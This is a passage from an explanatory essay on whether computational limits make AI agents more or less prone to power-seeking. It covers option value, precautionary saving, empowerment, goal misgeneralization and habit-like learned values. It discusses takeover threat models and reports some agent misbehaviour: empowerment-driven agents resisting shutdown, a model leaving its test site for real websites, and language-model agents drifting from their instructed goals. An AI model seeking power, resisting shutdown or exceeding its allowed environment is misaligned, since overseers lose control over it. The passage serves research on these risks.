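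Levinstein and Rushing conclude that an agent with a distant goal will generally seek goal robust power. They are much less sure that it will seek resource control power, the kind that could endanger people. Money isn't especially useful to someone who wants to be a Catholic monk, and being president would get in the way of a career in professional baseball. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π needs computer chips, but it might decide that relying on a healthy economy to keep producing better ones is more dependable than seizing the factories. They say we should be agnostic about whether a system will seek resource control power unless we know its goal, and they personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

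Their account also limits which agents the argument covers. To seek goal robust power, an agent has to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, and judge how likely its plans are to fail. It also has to work backwards from its goal to the conditions that must hold first, and do the same for each of those conditions. For example, a traveller might try the train first because a taxi would still be available afterwards, but to choose for that reason, the traveller has to consider both options.

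An agent that can't plan at all can't do any of this. The argument works best for an agent that plans well enough to expect surprises but not well enough to know what they will be.

### The value of not choosing yet

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose an agent can carry out only one of two projects, and each is independently worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent commits to one now, it gets 5 on average. If it keeps both open until it can compute their values, it gets 10 unless both are worth 0, which happens a quarter of the time. It then gets 7.5 on average, so the option value is 2.5.

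Now suppose the payoffs are 12 steps away and the agent can put off its choice for six steps. The gain depends on its lookahead depth:

| Lookahead depth | Choosing now | Choosing six steps later | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 to 11 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 or more | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

An agent with a depth of 12 can already see which project to choose, so it gains nothing by waiting. An agent with a depth of 5 also gains nothing, because it still can't see the payoffs when it has to choose. Option value is highest for agents with depths between these two.

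The same is true if the agent's forecasts are imperfect. If it forecasts each payoff correctly with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, choosing the project with the better forecast is worth 2.5 + 5p. This is 5 if the forecasts are no better than a coin toss and 7.5 if they are always right. The gain from waiting is five times the increase in p, so a poor forecaster gains nothing by waiting unless its forecasts will improve. An agent gains 1 by waiting if its accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, and the same if it would rise from 80% to 100%.

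Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed irreversible decisions such as building on a wilderness. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an additional benefit, because they can still build later but can't undo the building. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the agent with two projects cares only about its average payoff and still gains 2.5 by waiting.

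Quasi-option value can also count against a power grab. A failed attempt could get an agent shut down for good, so if it is unsure of success and could try later, it has a reason to wait. The reason is weaker if the opportunity won't last.

David Kreps's 1979 work on the preference for flexibility concerns people who are uncertain about their future tastes. A diner who doesn't know whether they will want fish or steak tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both, while a diner who knows they will want fish has no use for the steak. An agent with limited computation can be in the undecided diner's position even if its goal never changes, because it may not know which means to that goal it will want.

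### Saving for an unpredictable future

An uncertain agent might also want a reserve of resources. Suppose it earns 1 now and will earn either 0.5 or 1.5 later, with even odds. Its savings earn no interest, and its utility in each period is the logarithm of what it spends. How much should it save?

If the agent saves nothing, a little extra spending now is worth 1 per unit. Later, it is worth 1/0.5 = 2 per unit if the agent's income is low and 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 if its income is high, which averages 1.33. The agent should therefore move some of its spending to the later period. The two values become equal when it saves about 0.11. If its later income is certain to be 1, it saves nothing.

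Economists call this precautionary saving, and it requires more than a dislike of risk. An agent whose utility from spending c is c − c²/4 dislikes risk but saves nothing in this example. The value of extra spending falls linearly as the agent spends more, so it rises as much in the bad case as it falls in the good one. With logarithmic utility, that value rises much more in the bad case than it falls in the good one. Miles Kimball, who analysed this condition in 1990, called it prudence. An AI system whose reward was proportional to what it spent would have no such reason to build up a reserve.

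In this example, the world itself is uncertain. A bounded agent may instead know all the facts that determine its later income but be unable to calculate it. If it assigns even odds to incomes of 0.5 and 1.5, it faces the same decision and saves 0.11.

By comparison, an agent that can do the calculation saves 0.25 if the answer is 0.5 and borrows 0.25 if the answer is 1.5. If both answers are equally common, it saves nothing on average, so the computational limit increases saving.

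The comparison changes if neither agent can borrow. The agent that can do the calculation then saves 0.25 in half of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.125. This is slightly more than the 0.11 saved by the agent that can't. So even an agent that handles its ignorance sensibly may accumulate less than one that knows the answer.

### Uncertainty that an agent doesn't notice

A bounded agent may also be unaware of how little it knows. If it treats its best guess of 1 as certain, it saves nothing. Ilut and Valchev's *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* studies a related problem in a model of household saving. Each household knows its wealth, the risks to its income and the rules of the economy, but not how much it should spend at each level of wealth, which takes mental effort to work out.

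A household starts with an estimate based on its past conclusions in similar situations. If that estimate seems too uncertain, it thinks again and gets a noisy signal of the right answer. Otherwise, it acts on the estimate. Households therefore think hard in unfamiliar situations and rely on habit in familiar ones, even if the habit is a mistake.

This can keep a household poor. If it overestimates how much it should spend, it runs down its savings until almost nothing is left. Its situation then changes little and becomes familiar, so it rarely reconsiders. A household that knows its income is only temporarily high, perhaps because of severance pay, can make a similar mistake. It spends as usual until the money stops, because nothing prompts it to reconsider sooner.

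In the simulations, 22% of households have savings worth less than two months' income, compared with 0.7% in a version of the model where every household knows the best policy. In the real data Ilut and Valchev use for comparison, the figure is 23%. They chose the cost of thinking to match how much the wealthiest households spend out of extra income, not to match the 23%.

The limit on thinking leaves some households with very little, but others settle at high levels of wealth, with more than they would otherwise have. Total saving is therefore higher than in the model without the limit. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one household has everything, rises from 0.39 to 0.58.

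These households are also "naive about their bounded rationality". When they think, they try to work out the best policy for somebody who always knew what to do, so they don't allow for their own future mistakes. Ilut and Valchev add that households that did allow for them could get stuck in the same ways.

The model describes people rather than AI systems, but it shows that agents do not reliably become cautious when thinking takes effort. An AI system would accumulate resources because it can't plan well only if it recognised that limitation or had learned a habit of accumulating them.

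### When more options mean more work

Options can also be a burden to an agent that finds it costly to compare them. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, represent the value of a menu A to such an agent as

V(A) = max over G of [expected value of the best choice from A after thinking in way G − c(G)]

Here G is a way of thinking about the decision, and c(G) is the penalty for the computation it uses. Thinking harder leads to a better choice but carries a larger penalty, and the agent picks the G with the best trade-off.

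Ergin and Sarver open with the example of a diner who will go to a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant, depending on a coin toss. The diner can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss or wait and choose after it. They suggest that someone who finds it an effort to think about food would rather wait, to avoid thinking about a menu they won't need.

Suppose a dish picked without thought is worth 5, a dish picked after thinking about the menu is worth 7.5, and thinking about either menu reduces the total value by 1. A diner who waits thinks about only one menu and gets 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. Choosing in advance is worth at most 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, because the diner has to think about both menus to be sure of a good dish. If thinking took nothing away, both approaches would be worth 7.5. So putting off a decision can be more valuable when thinking reduces the total.

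Having more to choose from is a different matter. Suppose the agent has several of the earlier projects, each of which pays 10 or 0 with even odds. It can check them one at a time, and stops when it finds one that pays 10. It doesn't need to check the last one, since it would choose that project anyway. On average, it gets the following, after subtracting the cost of checking:

| Projects available | Checking is free | Each check costs 1 | Each check costs 3 |
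|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 5 |

A second project raises the agent's expected payoff by 2.5 if checking subtracts nothing, but by only 1.5 if each check subtracts 1. If each check subtracts 3, the agent does best by picking a project without checking, so extra projects add nothing. In this example, extra options are worth less to an agent with more limited computation, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from robustness.

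None of these agents is worse off with more projects. Ergin and Sarver, following Kreps, assume more generally that extra options never make an agent worse off, because it can ignore them and think as it did before. They acknowledge that regret or temptation could make someone prefer a smaller menu, but leave both out of their model.

A search program can't always ignore extra options easily, and they can leave it worse off. The planner in the corridor can examine all 64 sequences of six left or right moves, so it finds the chest. If it had two more actions that do nothing, didn't know they were useless, and could still examine only 64 sequences, it could look just three steps ahead, because 4³ = 64. It would then take the coin and miss 9 units of reward.

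### A bias towards having more choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines whether a perfectly rational agent would tend to prefer more choices if we knew nothing about its desires. He notes that more choices can be worse because they take longer to consider or because other people resent them. But he finds that if we treat the agent's desires as random, it is more likely to make choices that lead to further choices.

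In one of his examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes, and the agent has to take the last one if it has refused the others. If its desires are random, it has a one in five chance of liking the first prize best, so on the first day it waits 80% of the time. It waits because it wants one of the later prizes, and it doesn't need to value choice for its own sake.

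Computational limits don't cause this bias, and they can weaken it. If the agent can evaluate only today's and tomorrow's prizes and ignores the rest, it waits half the time. If it can evaluate only today's prize but knows that every prize has a random value between 0 and 1, its best strategy is to wait unless today's is worth more than about 0.74. It then waits 74% of the time, still less often than an agent that can evaluate all five.

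A computational limit strengthens the bias if the agent can't yet evaluate even today's prize but expects to be able to evaluate later prizes when they arrive. It should then always wait, just as the agent that couldn't compare careers always went to trade school.

Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different outcomes, its expected value averages outcomes the agent likes with ones it dislikes, so it is seldom the most attractive action. This bias can work against power-seeking, because the results of acquiring new technology or confronting people are often hard to predict.

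The third bias is towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first. With random desires, it keeps its current ones two times in three, because it can then have whichever prize it now prefers.

An agent that prefers more choices won't necessarily protect itself. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

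### Do these incentives lead to a power grab?

The incentives to accumulate mostly weaken as an agent acquires more. When checking is free, a second project adds 2.5 to the agent's expected value, while a tenth adds about 0.01. The precautionary saver sets aside 11% of its income and spends the rest.

The incentives may not weaken in the same way if the agent has rivals. A small reserve can protect it against a broken server, but not against somebody who can take the whole reserve or switch the agent off. To be safe from that person, the agent may need more power than they have, and still more if they respond by acquiring more. Levinstein and Rushing accept that a takeover might be one of the best plans for an AI that saw people as a real threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that people also need.

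This is the most plausible way for a desire for robustness to lead to a power grab. But a power grab is a poor way to avoid surprises, since many people would respond to it and the agent would have to predict how. An agent that builds up reserves because it knows its forecasts are unreliable has good reason to distrust its forecast that a takeover would succeed, though an agent as unaware of its limits as Ilut and Valchev's households might attempt one anyway.

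## Can a drive to keep options open replace lookahead?

An agent that can't work out which options it will need could try to have as many as possible. It would need a way to compare situations by the options they offer, ideally without working out what each option is good for. Researchers have proposed a measure for this, called empowerment, and some have built agents that pursue only empowerment.

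### Options measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrow an idea from the theory of communication. A channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information, in bits, that the received signal can contain about the one sent. They treat an agent's next n actions as the signal sent and its sensor reading n steps later as the signal received. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

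empowerment = max over p of I(n actions; sensor reading n steps later)

Here p assigns probabilities to sequences of actions, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits the reading reveals about the actions.

Suppose an agent on a large grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and can sense its exact position. From an open cell, its 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to only 13 different cells: its own, the four next to it and eight that are two steps away. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Here that is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

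| Situation | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Unable to move | 1 | 0 bits |

Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. An agent with one button that turns a lamp red and another that turns it green has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button produces the wrong colour one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the colour is random whichever button the agent presses, it falls to zero.

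An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its designers want from it, because a shut-down agent has 0 bits of empowerment. It also has a reason to keep acquiring options. With random rewards, going from 50 possible end states to 100 adds less than 0.01 to the POWER measure that Turner and colleagues use. The same change adds one bit to empowerment, as much as going from one end state to two.

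Klyubin and colleagues sum up the drive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They compare it to a strategy in the board game Othello, where players improved once they learned to value mobility, the number of moves available to them. They also suggest that animals may have such a drive, because death seems too crude a signal for a small population to evolve an aversion to everything it needs to avoid. Their experiments don't test this, because they used empowerment to design a simulated agent's sensors and movements, not to choose its actions.

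### Empowerment also needs lookahead

To calculate its empowerment over n steps, an agent must work out where n actions can lead, so the drive still requires search even though it doesn't require knowing the goal. In the corridor with the coin and the chest, the chest is four steps beyond the key. Three moves from the key's cell can end in any of four cells whether or not the agent is holding the key, so its three-step empowerment is 2 bits either way.

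Looking further ahead takes as much computation as it does in any blind search. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps. The standard exact method also has to list every state, and if each state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are about 10¹²⁰ states.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the lists by training a neural network to guess which actions an agent took from the states where it started and finished. If the network guesses well, the actions must have made a recognisable difference. For any way of choosing the actions,

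empowerment ≥ H(actions) + average of log₂ q(actions | start, finish)

H is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the result, and q is the probability that the network gives to the actions the agent took. Suppose an agent picks one of four sequences at random, so H is 2 bits. If the network always gives the right sequence a probability of 1, the second term is zero and the estimate is 2 bits. If it can only narrow the choice to two equally likely sequences, the second term is −1 and the estimate is 1 bit. Training adjusts both the network and the agent's choice of sequences to raise the estimate. The agent learns from its own experience and doesn't need a model of the world.

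In environments with at most 400 states, Mohamed and Rezende could also calculate empowerment exactly. Both their approximation and the exact calculation gave the highest empowerment in the middle of a large room and near the doors between two rooms. Empowerment was lower near a box the agent couldn't move and higher near one it could.

They also tested agents that got no external reward and always chose the action expected to lead to the highest empowerment. With a horizon of only five steps, an agent in a maze filling with lava built a wall to keep the lava out, and another learned to escape from a predator. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

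These agents protected themselves and valued a tool without making long plans, which supports the view that a bounded agent can show some of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. But Mohamed and Rezende made empowerment the agents' only objective, so the behaviour isn't evidence that agents with other goals would do the same. They also note that an agent driven by empowerment is curious only about what it can reach within its horizon.

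Their method takes less computation, but the calculation is still difficult. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) describes estimating empowerment as a significant problem even when the agent can see the whole state and knows how the world works.

### A force towards more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose a similar idea in physics. They imagine a force that pushes an object towards positions from which it could follow a wider variety of paths:

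F = T × gradient of S(X, τ)

S is the entropy of the possible paths that start from the present state X and last for time τ. It is higher when there are more paths and their probabilities are more even. The gradient points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

In their simulations, the force pushed a particle to the middle of a box. It moved a cart so that the pole hanging from it swung upright and stayed there. In a third simulation, a large disc that couldn't fit into a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed another disc inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled together on a string and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare these results to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals.

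Path entropy and empowerment can differ sharply. A leaf in a gusty wind has many possible paths but no empowerment, because it takes no actions. The agent on the grid has 3.70 bits of empowerment in a world without randomness, but the entropic force disappears if neither the object nor its surroundings involve any randomness.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that adaptive behaviour in general might come from agents trying to keep many futures open. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* pointed out that this reverses the order of events in the usual science-fiction story, where machines become intelligent first and then try to take over.

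The simulations don't establish that claim, because the researchers imposed the force on the objects. They also don't show how to do without lookahead, since interesting behaviour appeared only when τ was longer than the system's time scale, such as the time the pole needs to swing through half a circle. A real agent would have to estimate the force, and Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest it could do so by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world.

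### Material and mobility in chess

Chess programs have long saved computation by searching only some number of moves ahead and scoring each position they reach, since the game usually isn't over by then. Programmers call the scoring rule an evaluation function. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed one that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts a little for weak pawns and adds 0.1 for each available move. A player who is a rook ahead but has ten fewer moves than the opponent is therefore ahead by 5 − 1 = 4 points.

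Material and mobility matter in chess, although the rules don't reward them, because a player with more pieces and more moves usually has more ways to win, including ways that the program hasn't found. Scoring a position by counting pieces and moves takes almost no computation, whereas calculating empowerment 20 moves ahead would be harder than the search that the score is supposed to replace. The score needs so little computation because people had already learned, over centuries of play, which features of a position tend to lead to a win. Most of the strongest programs now use neural networks that learn how to score positions.

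A chess program that can calculate to the end of the game doesn't need to score positions along the way. Computers have solved the endgames with up to seven pieces by working backwards from the final positions, and a program can look up the result in a table. Sometimes the best move in the table gives up power. When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player normally exchanges it for a queen, which can make every move a rook can and more. In a few positions, though, taking a queen allows a draw by stalemate, while taking a rook wins. A program with the table takes the rook in these positions, even though one that scores the board immediately after the exchange would choose the queen.

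In this case, the limited program gives power more weight than an optimal player does, as the other side of the dispute would predict. How much weight a limited player should give it also depends on the player's abilities, since Levinstein and Rushing observe that these affect which positions reliably lead to victory. And a preference for mobility on the board gives a program no reason to seek money or hardware, because its evaluation function doesn't count them.

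### Giving a limited agent a different goal

If an agent can't plan well enough to achieve its designer's goal, the designer might do better to give it a different goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea in five experiments in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. The best internal reward is the one that leads the agent to earn the most objective reward.

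In the first experiment, a simulated bird forages for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each worm it eats gives an objective reward of 1, and a new worm then appears. The bird can see the worm but may have to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach it. If the worm is beyond its planning depth, all its actions look equally good and it chooses at random.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

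internal reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

The number c is how many steps ago the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part is zero if that was one step ago and 0.9b if it was ten steps ago. When b is positive, the bird tends to search the corridors systematically instead of wandering.

They searched for the best values of a and b at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The internal reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or at depths of 8 and 9, where it can find every worm without help. It helped a great deal at the depths in between, where a bird with the internal reward sometimes did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the objective reward. Option value followed the same pattern in the example of the two projects, where only agents with an intermediate lookahead depth gained by waiting.

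In the next three experiments, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it was limited in other ways. In one, it couldn't see a worm until it reached it. In another, its model of the world was wrong about a dark room where it couldn't tell two locations apart. In the third, its model was wrong about a place where a fan blew it away from the worm.

| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Random actions | Objective reward | Best internal reward | Best comparison agent |
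|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

When the worm was hidden, the bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.99 to actions the bird hadn't taken recently and only 0.15 to eating. In the dark room and near the fan, the best internal rewards penalised the bird for entering areas where its predictions had been wrong, so it took a longer route around them. The reward that worked best in the dark room also worked well near the fan, where the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps.

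The fifth experiment used a two-jointed arm that had to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip helped the arm learn at every setting except the one that represented the arm's position most crudely.

These results show that a limited agent can do better with a goal its designer doesn't share, but not that the goal should be power. Sorg and colleagues found that rewards for variety, accurate predictions and height were useful, but they didn't test a reward for keeping options open.

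*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that any practical approximation of AIXI needs an explicit reason to explore, and uses empowerment as that reason. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computation that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. It explores without any special drive because its search already accounts for the benefits of exploring. If the paper is right, computational limits give designers a reason to build in something like a desire for power. But the bird explored well without such a desire, so empowerment isn't the only drive that could lead an agent to explore.

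### Control that doesn't serve the goal

Empowerment measures how many different results an agent can bring about, regardless of how much they matter. Control of ten light switches gives an agent 10 bits, because the switches have 1,024 possible combinations, while choosing which of two candidates becomes president gives it 1 bit if the calculation stops at the election. An agent that cares only about empowerment would choose the switches. This resembles Thorstad's Dreamland, where a large number of harmless states outweighs a few important ones. So the drive leads to a power grab only if controlling people gives the agent more distinguishable results within its horizon than any easier option does.

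A designer could instead add a small reward for empowerment to the agent's main goal, much as Shannon added 0.1 for each available move. The agent would then collect options when its main goal gave it little guidance and mostly ignore them otherwise. But if the added reward were too large, the agent might never use its options, because committing to a plan usually means giving some up.

In nearly all of this work, people chose the drive. Sorg and colleagues also picked components for each internal reward that they expected to help, then searched for the best weights. Their follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), adjusts the internal reward while the agent runs, so the designers don't have to find it in advance.

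Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat evolution as the designer of animals' drives. Animals that find certain things rewarding leave more offspring, so useful drives can spread without anyone choosing them. This is one way a drive to keep options open could arise. Whether AI training does something similar depends on which values it reinforces.

### What players of an alchemy game combine

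People seem to have some preference for options. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make up to 720 others. Only about 1.3% of possible combinations work, and the game offers no prize for finding them.

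Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. Combining clay with life makes a human, which leads to 83 more elements, while combining space with life makes an alien, which leads to only one. This measure is simpler than channel capacity, but it also counts future options.

Players can't see the full tree of combinations, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate what each combination was likely to produce from the meanings of words. They compared the combinations players chose with random alternatives. Empowerment (standardised effect 0.38) predicted the choices better than a tendency to try neglected elements (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after making an element that led to many others.

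To find out where this preference came from, Brändle and colleagues ran two smaller versions of the game in which the same combinations worked. In one, 97 people played with ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played with meaningless names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had an effect of 0.30 in the first version, but the researchers found no evidence of a drive for it in the second. People had apparently been using what they knew about humans and clay to recognise promising elements. Without that knowledge, they couldn't pursue empowerment by searching ahead, because they couldn't predict where a combination would lead.

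This suggests that knowledge can replace some lookahead, as it does in a chess program's evaluation function. It is weaker evidence that people want options for their own sake. A simpler model, in which players only try to make combinations that work, also described their behaviour well. Empowerment still had an effect after the researchers accounted for this. But the point of the game is to make new elements, so an element that leads to 83 others is directly useful to almost any player.

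### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much influence language models have when they play text games, browse websites and use software tools. They defined an agent's influence as how much knowing its choices helps predict later states when it behaves as it normally does, rather than as the most influence it could have. To estimate this, they compared how well one network can predict a later state from the present state and the agent's action with how well another can predict it from the present state alone.

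When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid of movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The agents also earned less reward. Less computation therefore gave them less control over their surroundings, which fits the view that computational limits weaken power-seeking. But the agents were trying to solve puzzles, so the result concerns their ability to influence their surroundings, not their drive to do so.

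In one test, an agent using GPT-4o with a short memory had to find a username and password on a hidden page, then use them to log in to the administration pages of a simulated shop. It logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps in empowerment to notice when an agent gains access to something important. The agent needed the access for its task, so logging in wasn't a sign that it was seeking power for other purposes.

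High scores don't always mean useful control. In a customer-service test, small models scored well because they made up many invalid commands and got a different error message for each. On Reddit tasks, the model Qwen performed poorly but still scored fairly high, partly because it left the test site for real websites in 40% of its attempts.

A low empowerment score can also be misleading. The measure depends on how much an agent's choices vary, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores zero there, whatever it gains. The agents in these experiments acted differently from one attempt to the next because their tasks varied. But an agent that took the same password every time, whether or not its task required it, would score zero at that step.

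## Can habits and learned rules of thumb encode power-seeking?

An agent that takes the same password every time, even when its task doesn't require it, may be acting from habit. If taking the password has usually led to reward, ordinary training can make it an automatic response, without anyone giving the agent a drive to keep its options open.

### How training stores the worth of a means

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much discounted reward the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it knows how. After each step, the algorithm updates the number:

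Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- r is the reward the agent has just received.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action in the next situation, s′.
- α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the number moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose an office robot has to pick up a keycard, go to a storeroom, unlock the door and put down a parcel. Only the last action earns a reward, of 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 1, putting down the parcel has a value of 10 after the first delivery, and the other actions are still at zero. After the second delivery, unlocking the door has a value of 9, and after the third, going to the storeroom has a value of 8.1. After the fourth, picking up the keycard has a value of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The robot now picks up the card because 7.29 is more than it expects from any other action at that point, and it doesn't have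 to look ahead.

The 7.29 contains no record of what the card is for. If deliveries stop earning reward, the values update backward one step at a time, just as they did when the robot first earned the reward, and the robot picks up the card four more times before its value reaches zero. If training has already ended, the value stays at 7.29.

When one means serves many ends, achieving any of them reinforces it. If the robot learns ten equally common tasks and eight of them need the keycard, then 1,000 successful runs reinforce picking up the card about 800 times, but the final step of each task only about 100 times. Training could therefore establish the means more firmly than any of the ends. Instrumental convergence can appear this way in an agent that never works out why the card is useful.

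### Telling a habit from a plan

Psychologists distinguish habits from plans by making the reward worthless and watching whether the behaviour continues. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the standard version of this devaluation test. Rodents learn to press a lever for food, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenters then make that food unappealing to half of them, for example by letting them eat their fill of it. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food.

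Finally, all the animals get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. If it still delivered food, the animals could learn from tasting it that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and even a habit would weaken. After moderate training, the animals that no longer want the food press less than the others, but after extensive training they keep pressing.

The result can mislead in either direction. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if experimenters don't reduce the reward's value enough, a goal-directed action can look like a habit, because an animal that is still slightly hungry has a reason to press.

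An agent can also pass this test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses agents that store a map of which states usually follow which, separately from the rewards in those states. For the office robot, the map might list 0.729 discounted future deliveries after picking up the card. Multiplying by the reward of 10 gives the same 7.29. If the reward falls to zero, so does the product, and the robot immediately leaves the card alone. Changing the storeroom's lock would be a better test. A planner that knew about the new lock would ignore the card, while the stored map would still list 0.729 deliveries until the robot tried the door.

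### Collecting keys that open nothing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran something close to a devaluation test on a trained network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent explores a maze of keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. These mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy.

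They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Half of the keys were useless, but the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often either behavior occurred, but they do report that the average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training.

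The agent found its way to keys through mazes it had never seen, so its behaviour wasn't a habit in the narrow sense of a fixed series of movements. It had apparently learned to value keys, and training put little pressure on it to learn a more precise goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar game, explains that in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still goes on to open chests, so its behaviour is hard to tell from that of an agent that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours.

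More varied training can prevent such mistakes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels of CoinRun, the agent became much less likely to run past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. These results support Thorstad's view that broader training reduces the scope of misgeneralisation.

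Even so, more capable systems can drift towards a means they have pursued for a long time. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave language-model agents an initial phase in which they pursued an instrumental goal. The longer that phase lasted, the further the agents' stated goals moved from the one in their instructions, and their behaviour drifted too. When there was no other pressure to drift, the agents that drifted almost always stated a mixture of the two goals rather than the competing goal alone, so the more capable systems made a milder version of the mistake.

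### Money as a learned reinforcer

People also learn to want money, which is useful mainly for what it can buy. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, compare two explanations. On the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. On the drug theory, money also acts directly on people's motivation, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar.

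They class the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's account as a drug theory. Skinner argued that something that regularly accompanies a reward can become rewarding itself. If it accompanies many different rewards, its appeal stops depending on whether the person lacks any particular one. A full stomach makes food less attractive, but it doesn't have the same effect on something associated with food, shelter and company. Similarly, if one of the eight tasks the keycard serves became worthless, the keycard's average value would barely fall.

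Inflation is a natural devaluation test, and the results are mixed. Lea and Webley report that people quickly lose interest in a currency that has lost its value, as the tool theory predicts. People in many Latin American and African countries with high inflation stopped wanting the local money but still wanted dollars. But experiments and surveys have found that people respond partly to a sum's face value rather than to what it will buy. Some people reportedly hang on to worthless currency, though the evidence is only anecdotal. Misers are a more extreme case of valuing money apart from what it buys.

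Lea and Webley conclude that money is both a tool and a drug, but they trace its drug-like effect to instincts for trading and for playing with objects rather than to Skinner's conditioning. An AI system need not have either instinct, so the comparison only weakly supports predictions about AI. It does show that an agent can have both a learned attachment to a resource and an ability to plan.

### Distilling a search into a network

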